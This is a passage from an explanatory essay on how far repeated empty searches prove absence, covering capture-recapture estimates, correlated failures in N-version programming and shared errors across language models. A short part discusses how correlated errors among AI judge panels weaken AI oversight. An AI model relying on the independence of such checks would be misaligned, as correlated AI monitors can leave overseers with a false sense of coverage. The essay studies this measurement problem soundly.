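Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, sent 50 questions such as "What is the best telemedicine app?" to six AI systems, 15 times each, and recorded which organisations the answers named. Żatuchin runs a company that sells audits of this kind. For the typical question, ten runs recovered 93 to 95% of the names that all 15 runs produced. That range fell to 89 to 95% after he corrected a filter that had discarded some names seen only once, which Chao's formula depends on.

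For Sonar, the one system with web search, the version of Chao's formula for repeated runs gave an estimate of zero names left to find for the typical question. Yet on 32 of the 50 questions, at least one name had appeared in only one run. On 12 of these, exactly one name had appeared once and none twice, and in that case the formula switches to a form that gives zero. Żatuchin therefore declined to use the formula to certify that a search was complete.

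Even a good estimate from repeated runs of one system can't account for names that system would never produce. For the typical question, the six systems together named 38.5 organisations, and the best single system named about 83% of those.

### The Lean test

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the AI system Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers began to shorten it by deleting unused definitions and lemmas. Each deletion relied on a claim of absence, and some of these claims were false. A volunteer, Takamatsu, deleted eight items after a text search found no use of them, but the search had skipped names that came after a dot. Six of the eight were still in use, and the code did not compile until he restored them.

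Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, then tried capture-recapture on the same material. When Lean compiles a file, it records which items the file uses. They built an index from these records. For 1,000 randomly chosen files, it listed 74,660 uses of items from other files. They took this index as the first list and the results of a simple text search as the second. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gave an estimate of about 91,300 uses, or 1.22 times the true number of 74,660. With a more careful text search, the estimate was 1.14 times the true number.

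The index was both the first list and the true answer, so *n*₁ equals *N*, and dividing the estimate *n*₁*n*₂/*m* by *N* leaves *n*₂/*m*. This ratio depends only on the share of the second list's entries that are correct. The simple search had missed 84% of the uses, but the ratio would still have been 1.22 if it had missed half or nearly all of them with the same share of false matches. The result therefore does not test how well two incomplete lists can be used to estimate what both have missed, which is the test that the literature reviews lacked. Takamatsu and colleagues state this limitation plainly and leave the test, with two incomplete text searches, for later work.

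In the study, about 18% of the simple search's matches were false, and these alone account for the excess. The 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, far from the true number. Such an interval accounts for chance but presumes that the method's assumptions hold, so a narrow interval is not evidence that they do. Some uses are also never named in the text, so no combination of text searches could count them.

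Takamatsu and colleagues add that an estimated total cannot settle whether a particular item is in use, which is what a volunteer needs to know before deleting a lemma.

### When both searches find nothing

If both searches used to check an absence claim find nothing, *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* are all zero, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chapman's version gives (1 × 1) / 1 − 1 = 0, which appears to confirm that nothing exists, but it would give the same result if neither person had searched.

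When the overlap is too small to give an estimate, Webster and Kemp add an assumption about how many items are likely to exist. Under the assumption they work through, two empty searches imply that half an item is missing on average. This figure comes entirely from the assumption, so it is the same for any subject and any pair of searchers.

Overlap shows how often each search finds things that exist, but two empty lists contain nothing to compare, so the miss rate has to come from comparable items already known to exist. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tests search filters this way, which are standard sets of terms for picking out randomised trials. It used 1,456 trials that were in MEDLINE and had been included in published reviews. The best filter retrieved 1,422 of them, or 98%.

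An average like this can hide large differences between reviews. Of the 34 trials that the best filter missed, 10 came from one of the 105 reviews. In *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, searches of MEDLINE and Embase found 85% of the studies included in nine reviews (256 of 302), but the share for individual reviews ranged from 60% to 100%. If an item is as likely to exist as not before the search, an empty search with a 15% miss rate leaves a 13% chance that it exists. With a 40% miss rate, the chance is 29%. The known items used to estimate the miss rate therefore need to closely resemble the item being sought, both in subject and in how well databases describe them.

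The known articles used to test a search need to be numerous, and the searcher should not have used them to design it. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* describes a search whose terms were revised to retrieve 30 articles judged important. The final search found 29 of them, but that 97% probably overstates the share of all relevant articles it found, because the terms had been fitted to those 30. Even if the 30 had played no part in the design, a search that misses 10% of relevant articles would find all of them about one time in 24.

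A team can run both searches on the same known items and count how many neither finds. This measures the joint miss rate without assuming that the searches are independent. The measured rate will still tend to be too low, because somebody has already found every item in the test, and items nobody has found yet are probably harder to find.

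## How two separate searches come to miss the same thing

Two people who search without contact can still miss the same item, for three main reasons. The item may be hard for anyone to find. Both may depend on the same resource, such as a database that lacks the item. Or one person may influence the other, for example by writing a report that makes another search look pointless.

Much of the theory comes from software engineering. Engineers sometimes protect a critical system with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. In the simplest case, two programs monitor a power plant and either one can shut it down, so the protection fails only on inputs that defeat both. This is the union rule, with programs as the searchers and inputs as the relevant items. Early advocates expected that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same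 input.

### Some items are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why working separately does not guarantee independent failures. Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on it. For searching, the difficulty *d* of an item is the share of comparable searchers who would miss it. Two searchers picked at random, working without contact, both miss that item with probability *d*². Averaging over all the relevant items gives:

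joint miss rate = average of *d*² = *m*² + variance of *d*

Here *m* is the average miss rate, and *m*² is what the joint miss rate would be if the searches missed items independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from item to item, and is zero if every item is equally hard and positive otherwise. In this model, two searchers never do better than they would if their misses were independent, and they almost always do worse.

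Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The difference arises because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

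The gap can be much larger for searches. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist, and each searcher has a 5% chance of missing each of 80 easy papers and an 80% chance of missing each of 20 hard ones. The average miss rate, *m*, is then 20%. If misses were independent, two searchers would both miss 4 papers on average, but they will both miss about 13, nearly all of them hard. The variance of *d* is 0.09, which added to the 0.04 expected under independence gives the joint miss rate of 0.13. Dividing the variance by *m* − *m*² gives the error correlation, which is 0.56.

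*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the reasoning with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, one searcher's miss is evidence that the item is hard to find, so the other searcher is more likely to miss it too.

Two searches can miss the same thing even when the average miss rate is low. In an invented example from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.37%, because the failures are concentrated on a few inputs that most programs get wrong. Adding a second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures.

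In literature searches, some references are also harder to find than others. In *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2022) checked which of the 2,080 references to included studies in 60 Cochrane reviews had been found by the reviews' own searches of MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of trials. The searches all missed 265 of the references, though each was in at least one of the databases. The missed references were more likely to date from before 1991 (28%, compared with 17% of those found) and to have no abstract. Most databases let users search only titles, abstracts, keywords and subject headings, so a record without an abstract has fewer words to match.

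How much the searches missed also depended on the type of treatment. The three databases held about 95% or more of the references on both drug and non-drug treatments, but the searches found 92% of the drug references and only 74% of the others. Ewald and colleagues suggest that studies of psychological treatments are harder to find with word searches because people can describe these treatments in many ways, while a drug has a few standard names.

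### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student so that the tests would not weed out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

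Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, only about 127 joint failures would be expected, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the angles are nearly equal and the computer works with limited precision.

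The results started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the results on how Knight and Leveson had run the experiment. They objected that students had written a small program as classwork and that the testing was inadequate. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

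Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the other study had never tested for independence. Independence concerns whether programs fail on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. Two searchers can likewise miss the same paper through different mistakes, for example if one uses the wrong search term and the other misreads the title.

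Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one their critics recommended. Failures in that study were not independent either. Their reply is convincing on whether failures are independent, since the critics had no contrary measurements. But all of these experiments used students, so they don't show how often professionals' programs would fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI, and joint failures were again far more common than they would be if the programs failed independently.

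A second program was still very useful. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that the average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. Using two programs therefore prevented about 98% of the failures, even though joint failures were more than 30 times as common as the roughly 0.4 in a million expected if programs failed independently.

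### Searchers who find different items hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all searchers as drawn from the same population, for whom the same items are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to people who use different methods. If method A has average miss rate *m*ₐ and method B has *m*ᵦ, then:

joint miss rate = *m*ₐ*m*ᵦ + covariance of the two difficulties

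The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be hard to find under both methods. It is negative if items that are hard to find under one method tend to be easy under the other, and then two searchers together miss fewer items than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose half of the relevant papers use unusual terms and the other half are rarely cited. Someone searching by keyword misses 50% of the papers with unusual terms and 10% of the rarely cited ones. Someone following citations misses 10% of the papers with unusual terms and 50% of the rarely cited ones. Each misses 30% overall, so two searchers would both miss 9% if their misses were independent across all the papers. If their misses are independent only within each half, two keyword searchers both miss 13%, while a keyword searcher and a citation searcher both miss 5%.

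Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. In searching, too, much of the difficulty is probably shared, because an old paper with no abstract and no citations is hard to find by either keyword or citation search. Using different methods can still help when the covariance is positive. In these models, the joint miss rate of a mixed pair, with one searcher using each method, is never higher than the average of the joint miss rates for two keyword searchers and for two citation searchers. But a mixed pair can do worse than two people using the better method if the other method misses far more.

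### A component that both searchers depend on

Adding searchers eventually turns up items that are merely hard to find. If ten searchers each independently miss 80% of a group of 20 papers, together they will miss only about 2. But extra searchers do not help with a shared blind spot, which is a set of items that all the searchers in use are unable or very unlikely to find.

The three databases that Ewald and colleagues examined had such a blind spot. Of the 2,080 references, 91 (4.4%) were in none of them. Most were conference abstracts, trial registrations, theses and other material outside journals, but 20 were journal articles. Anyone who searched only those databases would have missed all 91, whatever search terms they used. In about a quarter of the reviews, the databases lacked at least 8% of the references. Two searchers can also miss the same thing because they were given the same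 badly worded question or the same list of search terms.

A simple model shows what this does to an absence claim. Let *c* be the fraction of relevant items that no searcher can reach, and let each searcher independently miss a fraction *r* of the rest. With *k* searchers:

joint miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ᵏ

The second term shrinks as the number of searchers grows, but *c* stays the same. The table compares independent searchers with searchers who share a 5% blind spot. In both cases, each searcher misses 20% of all relevant items, and the item has a 50% chance of existing before anyone searches.

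| Empty searches | Joint miss rate, independent | Probability that the item exists | Joint miss rate, 5% blind spot | Probability that the item exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

With the blind spot, the fourth search adds very little and later ones add almost nothing. However many searches come back empty, the probability that the item exists never falls below *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the prior probability. With *p* at 0.5 and *c* at 5%, this floor is about 4.8%. For a question so natural that the prior is 90%, the floor is about 31%.

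Engineers describe the same problem in hardware with the β-factor, the probability that when one part fails, its backups fail too from the same cause. In the table, a quarter of what one searcher misses lies in the blind spot, which corresponds to a β-factor of 0.25. Littlewood cites sparse data on real equipment that put the β-factor between 0.07 and 0.4. He also warns that making each part more reliable may not reduce common-cause failures. Similarly, training searchers to use a database better lowers *r* but doesn't help them find what the database lacks.

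The correlation between two searchers' errors does not determine the size of their shared blind spot. For the searchers in the table, the correlation is about 0.21. Searchers with no blind spot would have almost the same miss rate and correlation if they each missed the same fifth of the items 57% of the time and the rest 11% of the time. Ten of these searchers would together miss fewer than one item in 1,000, while ten of the searchers in the table would miss one in 20.

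*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) proves that this limitation is general and gives an example with real systems. All 67 AI models tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and any mistakes in the answer key would also look like failures by every model.

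### One searcher influences the other

Two searchers can be influenced by the same source without talking to each other. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, one programming team finds an error in the shared specification, and the managers send a correction to every team. Knight and Leveson did much the same in their experiment, emailing everyone the answer when a student's question exposed a general flaw in the instructions. Such a correction prevents shared mistakes, but can create them if it is wrong. Similarly, two searchers might take advice from the same librarian, or both read a review that wrongly states that no studies exist.

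A second searcher can also be less likely to repeat the first one's misses. If the second knows where the first looked, as the peer examiners in the patent pilot did, they can look elsewhere, and the correlation between the two searchers' errors can even become negative.

### What a correlated second search is worth

Whatever causes it, the error correlation ρ determines how much a second empty search should lower the probability that an item exists. Rearranging the formula for the correlation gives the joint miss rate *j* of two searchers who each have miss rate *m*:

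*j* = *m*² + ρ(*m* − *m*²)

Bayes' rule, with *j* in place of *m*, then gives *pj* / (*pj* + 1 − *p*) as the probability that the item exists, given two empty searches.

Dividing *j* by *m* shows that the second searcher misses a fraction *m* + ρ(1 − *m*) of whatever the first one missed.

Take again the 1,000 questions with a prior of 0.5 and a miss rate of 20%. The first searcher missed 100 existing items, and an independent second searcher would miss 20 of them. With a correlation of 0.17, the second searcher misses about 34, and the probability that an item exists after two empty searches is 34/534, or about 6%. With a correlation of 0.68, the second searcher misses about 74, and the probability is 74/574, or about 13%. The correlation matters even more when the prior is high:

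| Error correlation | Second searcher's miss rate on items the first missed | After two empty searches, prior 50% | After two empty searches, prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.17 | 34% | 6.3% | 37.7% |
| 0.68 | 74% | 13.0% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 16.7% | 64.3% |

Deference produces the same figures. Suppose that when the second searcher hears the first found nothing, they give up without looking 17% of the time and otherwise search independently. They then miss 17% of the remaining items by not looking, plus 20% of the other 83%, or about 34% again.

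The formula also implies a limit on what skill can achieve. When ρ is positive, the second searcher misses at least a fraction ρ of the items the first missed, however low both miss rates are. With a correlation of 0.68, even two searchers who each miss only 1% of items would share more than two thirds of their misses.

### Why the overlap cannot reveal shared misses

Capture-recapture is an unreliable way to estimate how many items both searchers missed, because searchers who miss the same items also tend to find the same items. The extra overlap makes each searcher's recall look higher than it is, so the estimate is too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes this bias as a frequent problem in public health and population studies, where people on one list are often more likely to be on another.

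In the earlier example with 80 easy papers and 20 hard ones, each searcher finds 80 papers and both find 73 of them. Each list therefore has 7 papers that the other lacks, and the estimated number missed by both is 7 × 7 / 73, or less than one, when the true number is 13. Each searcher's estimated recall is 73/80, or 91%, but their true recall is 80%.

Ewald and colleagues published counts that allow the same check on real searches. The MEDLINE searches found 1,354 of the 2,080 references and the Embase searches found 1,276. Together they found 1,531, so 1,099 were on both lists, 255 only on the MEDLINE list and 177 only on the Embase list. The overlap formula gives an estimate of 255 × 177 / 1,099, or about 41 missed references. The searches actually missed 549. Of these, 271 were in neither database, and 278 were in at least one but the searches did not find them.

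Combining 60 reviews on different subjects makes the estimate worse, because some subjects are harder to search than others. Separate estimates for each review might be more accurate. But 549 is itself a minimum, because it includes only references that the review teams eventually found in some other way.

No one could have detected the error from the two lists alone. They provide three counts: items only on the first list, items only on the second and items on both. Those counts cannot determine the four unknowns: the total number of items, the recall of each search and the dependence between the searches. In the invented example, counts of 7, 7 and 73 are consistent with one missed paper if the searches are independent, 13 if they depend on each other as described, or hundreds if there is a large blind spot. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture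 surveys* (2020) states the general result that the data do not determine the size of the population without further assumptions.

Adding more lists reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) presents a method for several lists, but it still requires that one known pair of lists be independent among items with the same recorded features. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* describes this kind of assumption as untestable too.

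An analyst who does not want to assume that the searches are independent can instead assume limits on their dependence, as in the 2020 paper, and report a range of estimates. One way is to multiply the usual estimate of missed items by an odds ratio, which is 1 if the searches are independent and higher if they tend to find the same items. In the invented example, ratios from 1 to 20 give estimates of about 1 to 13 missed papers. For the MEDLINE and Embase searches, the estimate would have matched the 549 missed references only with a ratio of about 13. If the analyst is confident only that the searches tend to find the same items, the usual estimate is a minimum, and the two lists set no upper limit.

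## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

The overlap between two searchers' lists cannot show how many items both missed. With AI models, researchers can measure shared errors more directly by giving many models the same questions and checking their answers against a key. Many studies have now done this, nearly all on question answering, and they report three different measurements under similar names.

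Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 30 wrong. They have 20 of those wrong questions in common, and on 12 of the 20 they choose the same wrong option.

- **Wrong-answer agreement** is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%.
- **Error correlation** measures how far being wrong coincides, whatever the wrong answers are. Independent models would both be wrong on 9 questions. These two are both wrong on 20, which gives a correlation of 0.52.
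- **The all-wrong rate** is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Here it is 20%.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) shows how easily one can confuse how often two models are both wrong with how often they then give the same wrong answer. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 40 questions, both are wrong on 20, and both give the same wrong answer on 12. The rate of shared wrong answers is therefore 12 out of 40, or 30%. This is the product of how often both models are wrong (20 out of 40) and how often they then agree (12 out of 20), so a high value could come from either.

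Wrong-answer agreement is not useful for judging a claim of absence. A searcher can miss an item only by reporting nothing, so two searchers who both miss it always agree. Under the union rule, the all-wrong rate matters most because it corresponds to the joint miss rate.

### More accurate models agree more

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. However, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than random choice predicts.

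Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture on the second set. Agreement also depended on accuracy. On the four-option questions, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

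Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a similarity measure called CAPA, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and questions with *n* options, it is:

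*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1)

Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance, which gives a CAPA of 0. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar they were. Their similarity measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but two searchers who miss the same item have made the same mistake. An older measure, error consistency, considers only whether each model was right or wrong, which fits searching better. Goel and colleagues report that the trend is consistent across alternative measures.

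Two models can be wrong together less often even as the correlation between their errors rises. Two models that are each wrong 40% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 23% of questions. If their error rates fall to 10% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, they are both wrong on 6%.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers often use panels of AI models to grade other models' work, assuming that different judges will correct each other's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items. For each item, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the correlation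 between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

Kohli converted this correlation into a number of effective votes. Averaging *k* independent votes reduces the variance of the result to 1/*k* of the variance of a single vote. If every two votes have correlation ρ, averaging reduces it only to (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

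effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, so adding judges will never bring the total to three independent votes unless the average correlation falls.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Kohli's counts imply that the judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these items and disagreed on the other 22. Disagreement would at least have warned a user that something was wrong, but nine searchers who all miss a paper give the same answer, so the user gets no warning.

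The effective number of votes measures how much averaging helps, so it is only a rough guide to the union rule. At the panel's average error rate, 2.18 independent judges would all be wrong on 8.6% of items. The nine real judges were all wrong on 5.1%, the rate expected from about 2.6 independent judges.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a judge marked wrong may have sided with a large minority. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a separate test with definite answers, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and was worth 1.99 votes. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth 5.8 votes on the original items. That comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer,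 so most of them could never be wrong on the same item.

### Asking the same model again

Even if one model keeps giving the same answer to a question, that answer can be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones get far more of these questions right.

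Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between separate answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. If search errors were correlated to the same degree and each search had a 20% miss rate, a second run of the same model would miss 84% of what the first run missed. A different model would miss 54%, and a searcher whose errors were independent of the first run's would miss 20%.

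### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The error rates of two models and the correlation between their errors determine how often both are wrong, but error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often three or more models are all wrong. The table shows which models are wrong on each of four questions in two invented groups, one with models A, B and C and the other with D, E and F.

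| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | D and E |
| 3 | B | D and F |
| 4 | C | E and F |

Every model is wrong on half the questions. Any two models in the same group are both wrong on exactly one question in four, as expected if their errors were independent, so the correlations between their errors are all zero. Yet there is one question that every model in the first group gets wrong, and no such question for the second group.

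The only way to learn how often every model is wrong is to count. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and every model got the same 5.2% wrong. Of 63 hard programming problems, 5 (7.9%) were answered wrongly by all 18 models tested. Each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, which puts the true rate for such questions below about 3%.

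The science questions were multiple choice, and the format greatly affected how often all the models missed the same question. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free answers, every model was wrong on 10 of them (12.7%). With the options, at least one model answered each of the 79 correctly. The numbers are small, and some questions may become vague without their options, but the content was otherwise the same.

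Guessing is a likely reason, since 52 models guessing at random on a four-option question would all be wrong about three times in ten million. A searcher can't find a paper by guessing among four options, so the free-answer results are probably a better guide to searching.

Different models also make the same mistakes on yes-or-no questions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered about 3,000 such questions on the features of writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172.

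Models can also fail on different items when the answers are open-ended. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error in only one model's translation, and none had one in all four. The judges looked only at translations that had scored high on a measure of drift, so they may have missed errors in other models' versions of the same passages. Even so, many of the errors seem to come from the individual model rather than the passage.

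### Why a vote can fail when a union succeeds

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Voting fails when most models make the same mistake. If three models answer correctly and twelve choose the same wrong option, the vote is wrong even though their combined answers include the right one. In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

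The union succeeds only if someone can recognise the right answer. Recognising it on an exam question usually requires the answer key. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing which model to trust on each question, and they produced almost none of the possible gain. In a search, anyone can open the document that one searcher found and check whether it is relevant.

At least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random among four options would achieve 98.7%. The real models were individually far more accurate than random guessers, but they shared so many mistakes that together they covered no more questions.

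The five questions that every model got wrong also show that shared errors don't always come from a shared gap in knowledge. Manrique and colleagues judged that one question depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option.

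### What might cause shared errors

The most obvious explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) proposes this for three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro also suggests similar architectures and similar training from human feedback, and says his data cannot separate these three explanations. The correlation is hard to interpret because he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

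Shared ancestry contributes in some cases. Kim and colleagues found that two Meta models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But ancestry cannot explain every case. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each consisted of models from different companies, and the models in the Colombian law test grouped by ability more than by developer.

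Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which could spread mistakes between companies. Tieman and Markou suggest this may be one reason current models are so alike, but they did not test it. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The two models have no publicly stated connection, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether one was trained on the other's outputs.

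The role of item difficulty is harder to assess. Eckhardt and Lee showed that errors coincide whenever some items are harder than others for everyone. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, and Kohli found that difficulty explained just 7% of the panel's shortfall from what independent judges would achieve. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss questions that are easy for people but hard for all the models. A fact missing from everyone's training data is also a difficult item in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, so difficulty and shared training are not really competing explanations.

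Some of the apparent similarity between models' errors comes from the test format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended on a single small model.

### How much a different model helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of error rates from the effect of correlation. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability:

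*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This formula gives the rate at which two correlated searchers with equal error rates both miss. The first term is what the rate would be if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds.

They applied it to 15 models with downloadable weights, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict on whether a claim was true from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

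Correlation accounted for less than half of the shared error. With the first kind of probe, both models accepted 9.1% of false claims across all pairs. Independent errors would have produced 5.4 percentage points of that. A second searcher who misses less may therefore help more than one who is merely different from the first.

That conclusion depends on the models being fairly inaccurate. If two models each err 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both err in about 1.7% of cases, and about 85% of those shared errors are due to the correlation rather than chance. Using different models therefore matters more when the searchers are very good.

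Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the method misses the error because their answers are consistent. Similarly, when two searchers overlook the same paper, their reports contain no contradiction that would reveal the omission.

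Choosing models for diversity can reduce the number of questions they all get wrong. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well their answers to unrelated prompts compressed together, then used this measure to pick panels of five. In these panels, all five models were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in equally accurate panels (95% interval 0.05 to 0.72). The gain is small, and the models may not differ very much in the first place.

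### From answering questions to searching

Most of these tests asked models to answer from memory or to judge a text they were given. Models that all lack a fact in a memory test won't necessarily all miss it in a search, because the search can supply it. In the Colombian test, for instance, only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling that, according to Manrique and colleagues, came after the models' training data. A model with access to the ruling might have answered easily.

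Models still have to choose search terms, recognise relevant results and decide when to stop. The evidence from question answering makes it likely that similar models will make some of the same mistakes at these steps, but it doesn't measure how many. It also cannot reveal blind spots in the search tools.

Shared mistakes could make nine empty searches much weaker evidence that an item doesn't exist. Suppose the item is as likely as not to exist, and then nine AI searchers all fail to find it. If they miss items as often, and with as much overlap, as Kohli's nine judges made errors, there is still about a 5% chance that the item exists. If the searchers were equally accurate but their mistakes were independent, the chance would be about 0.004%. Giving several AI searchers the same known items to find, and counting how many they all miss, would show which figure is closer to the truth.

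## Two AI screeners reading the same records

Screening allows a version of that test, because people and several AI models can read the same titles and abstracts, and someone can then read the full papers to find out which records the screeners should have kept. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) did this during a real review, reported in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. Their counts show how often two runs of one model, two different models, a person and a model, or two human screenings missed the same papers.

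### Nine screenings of 1,131 records

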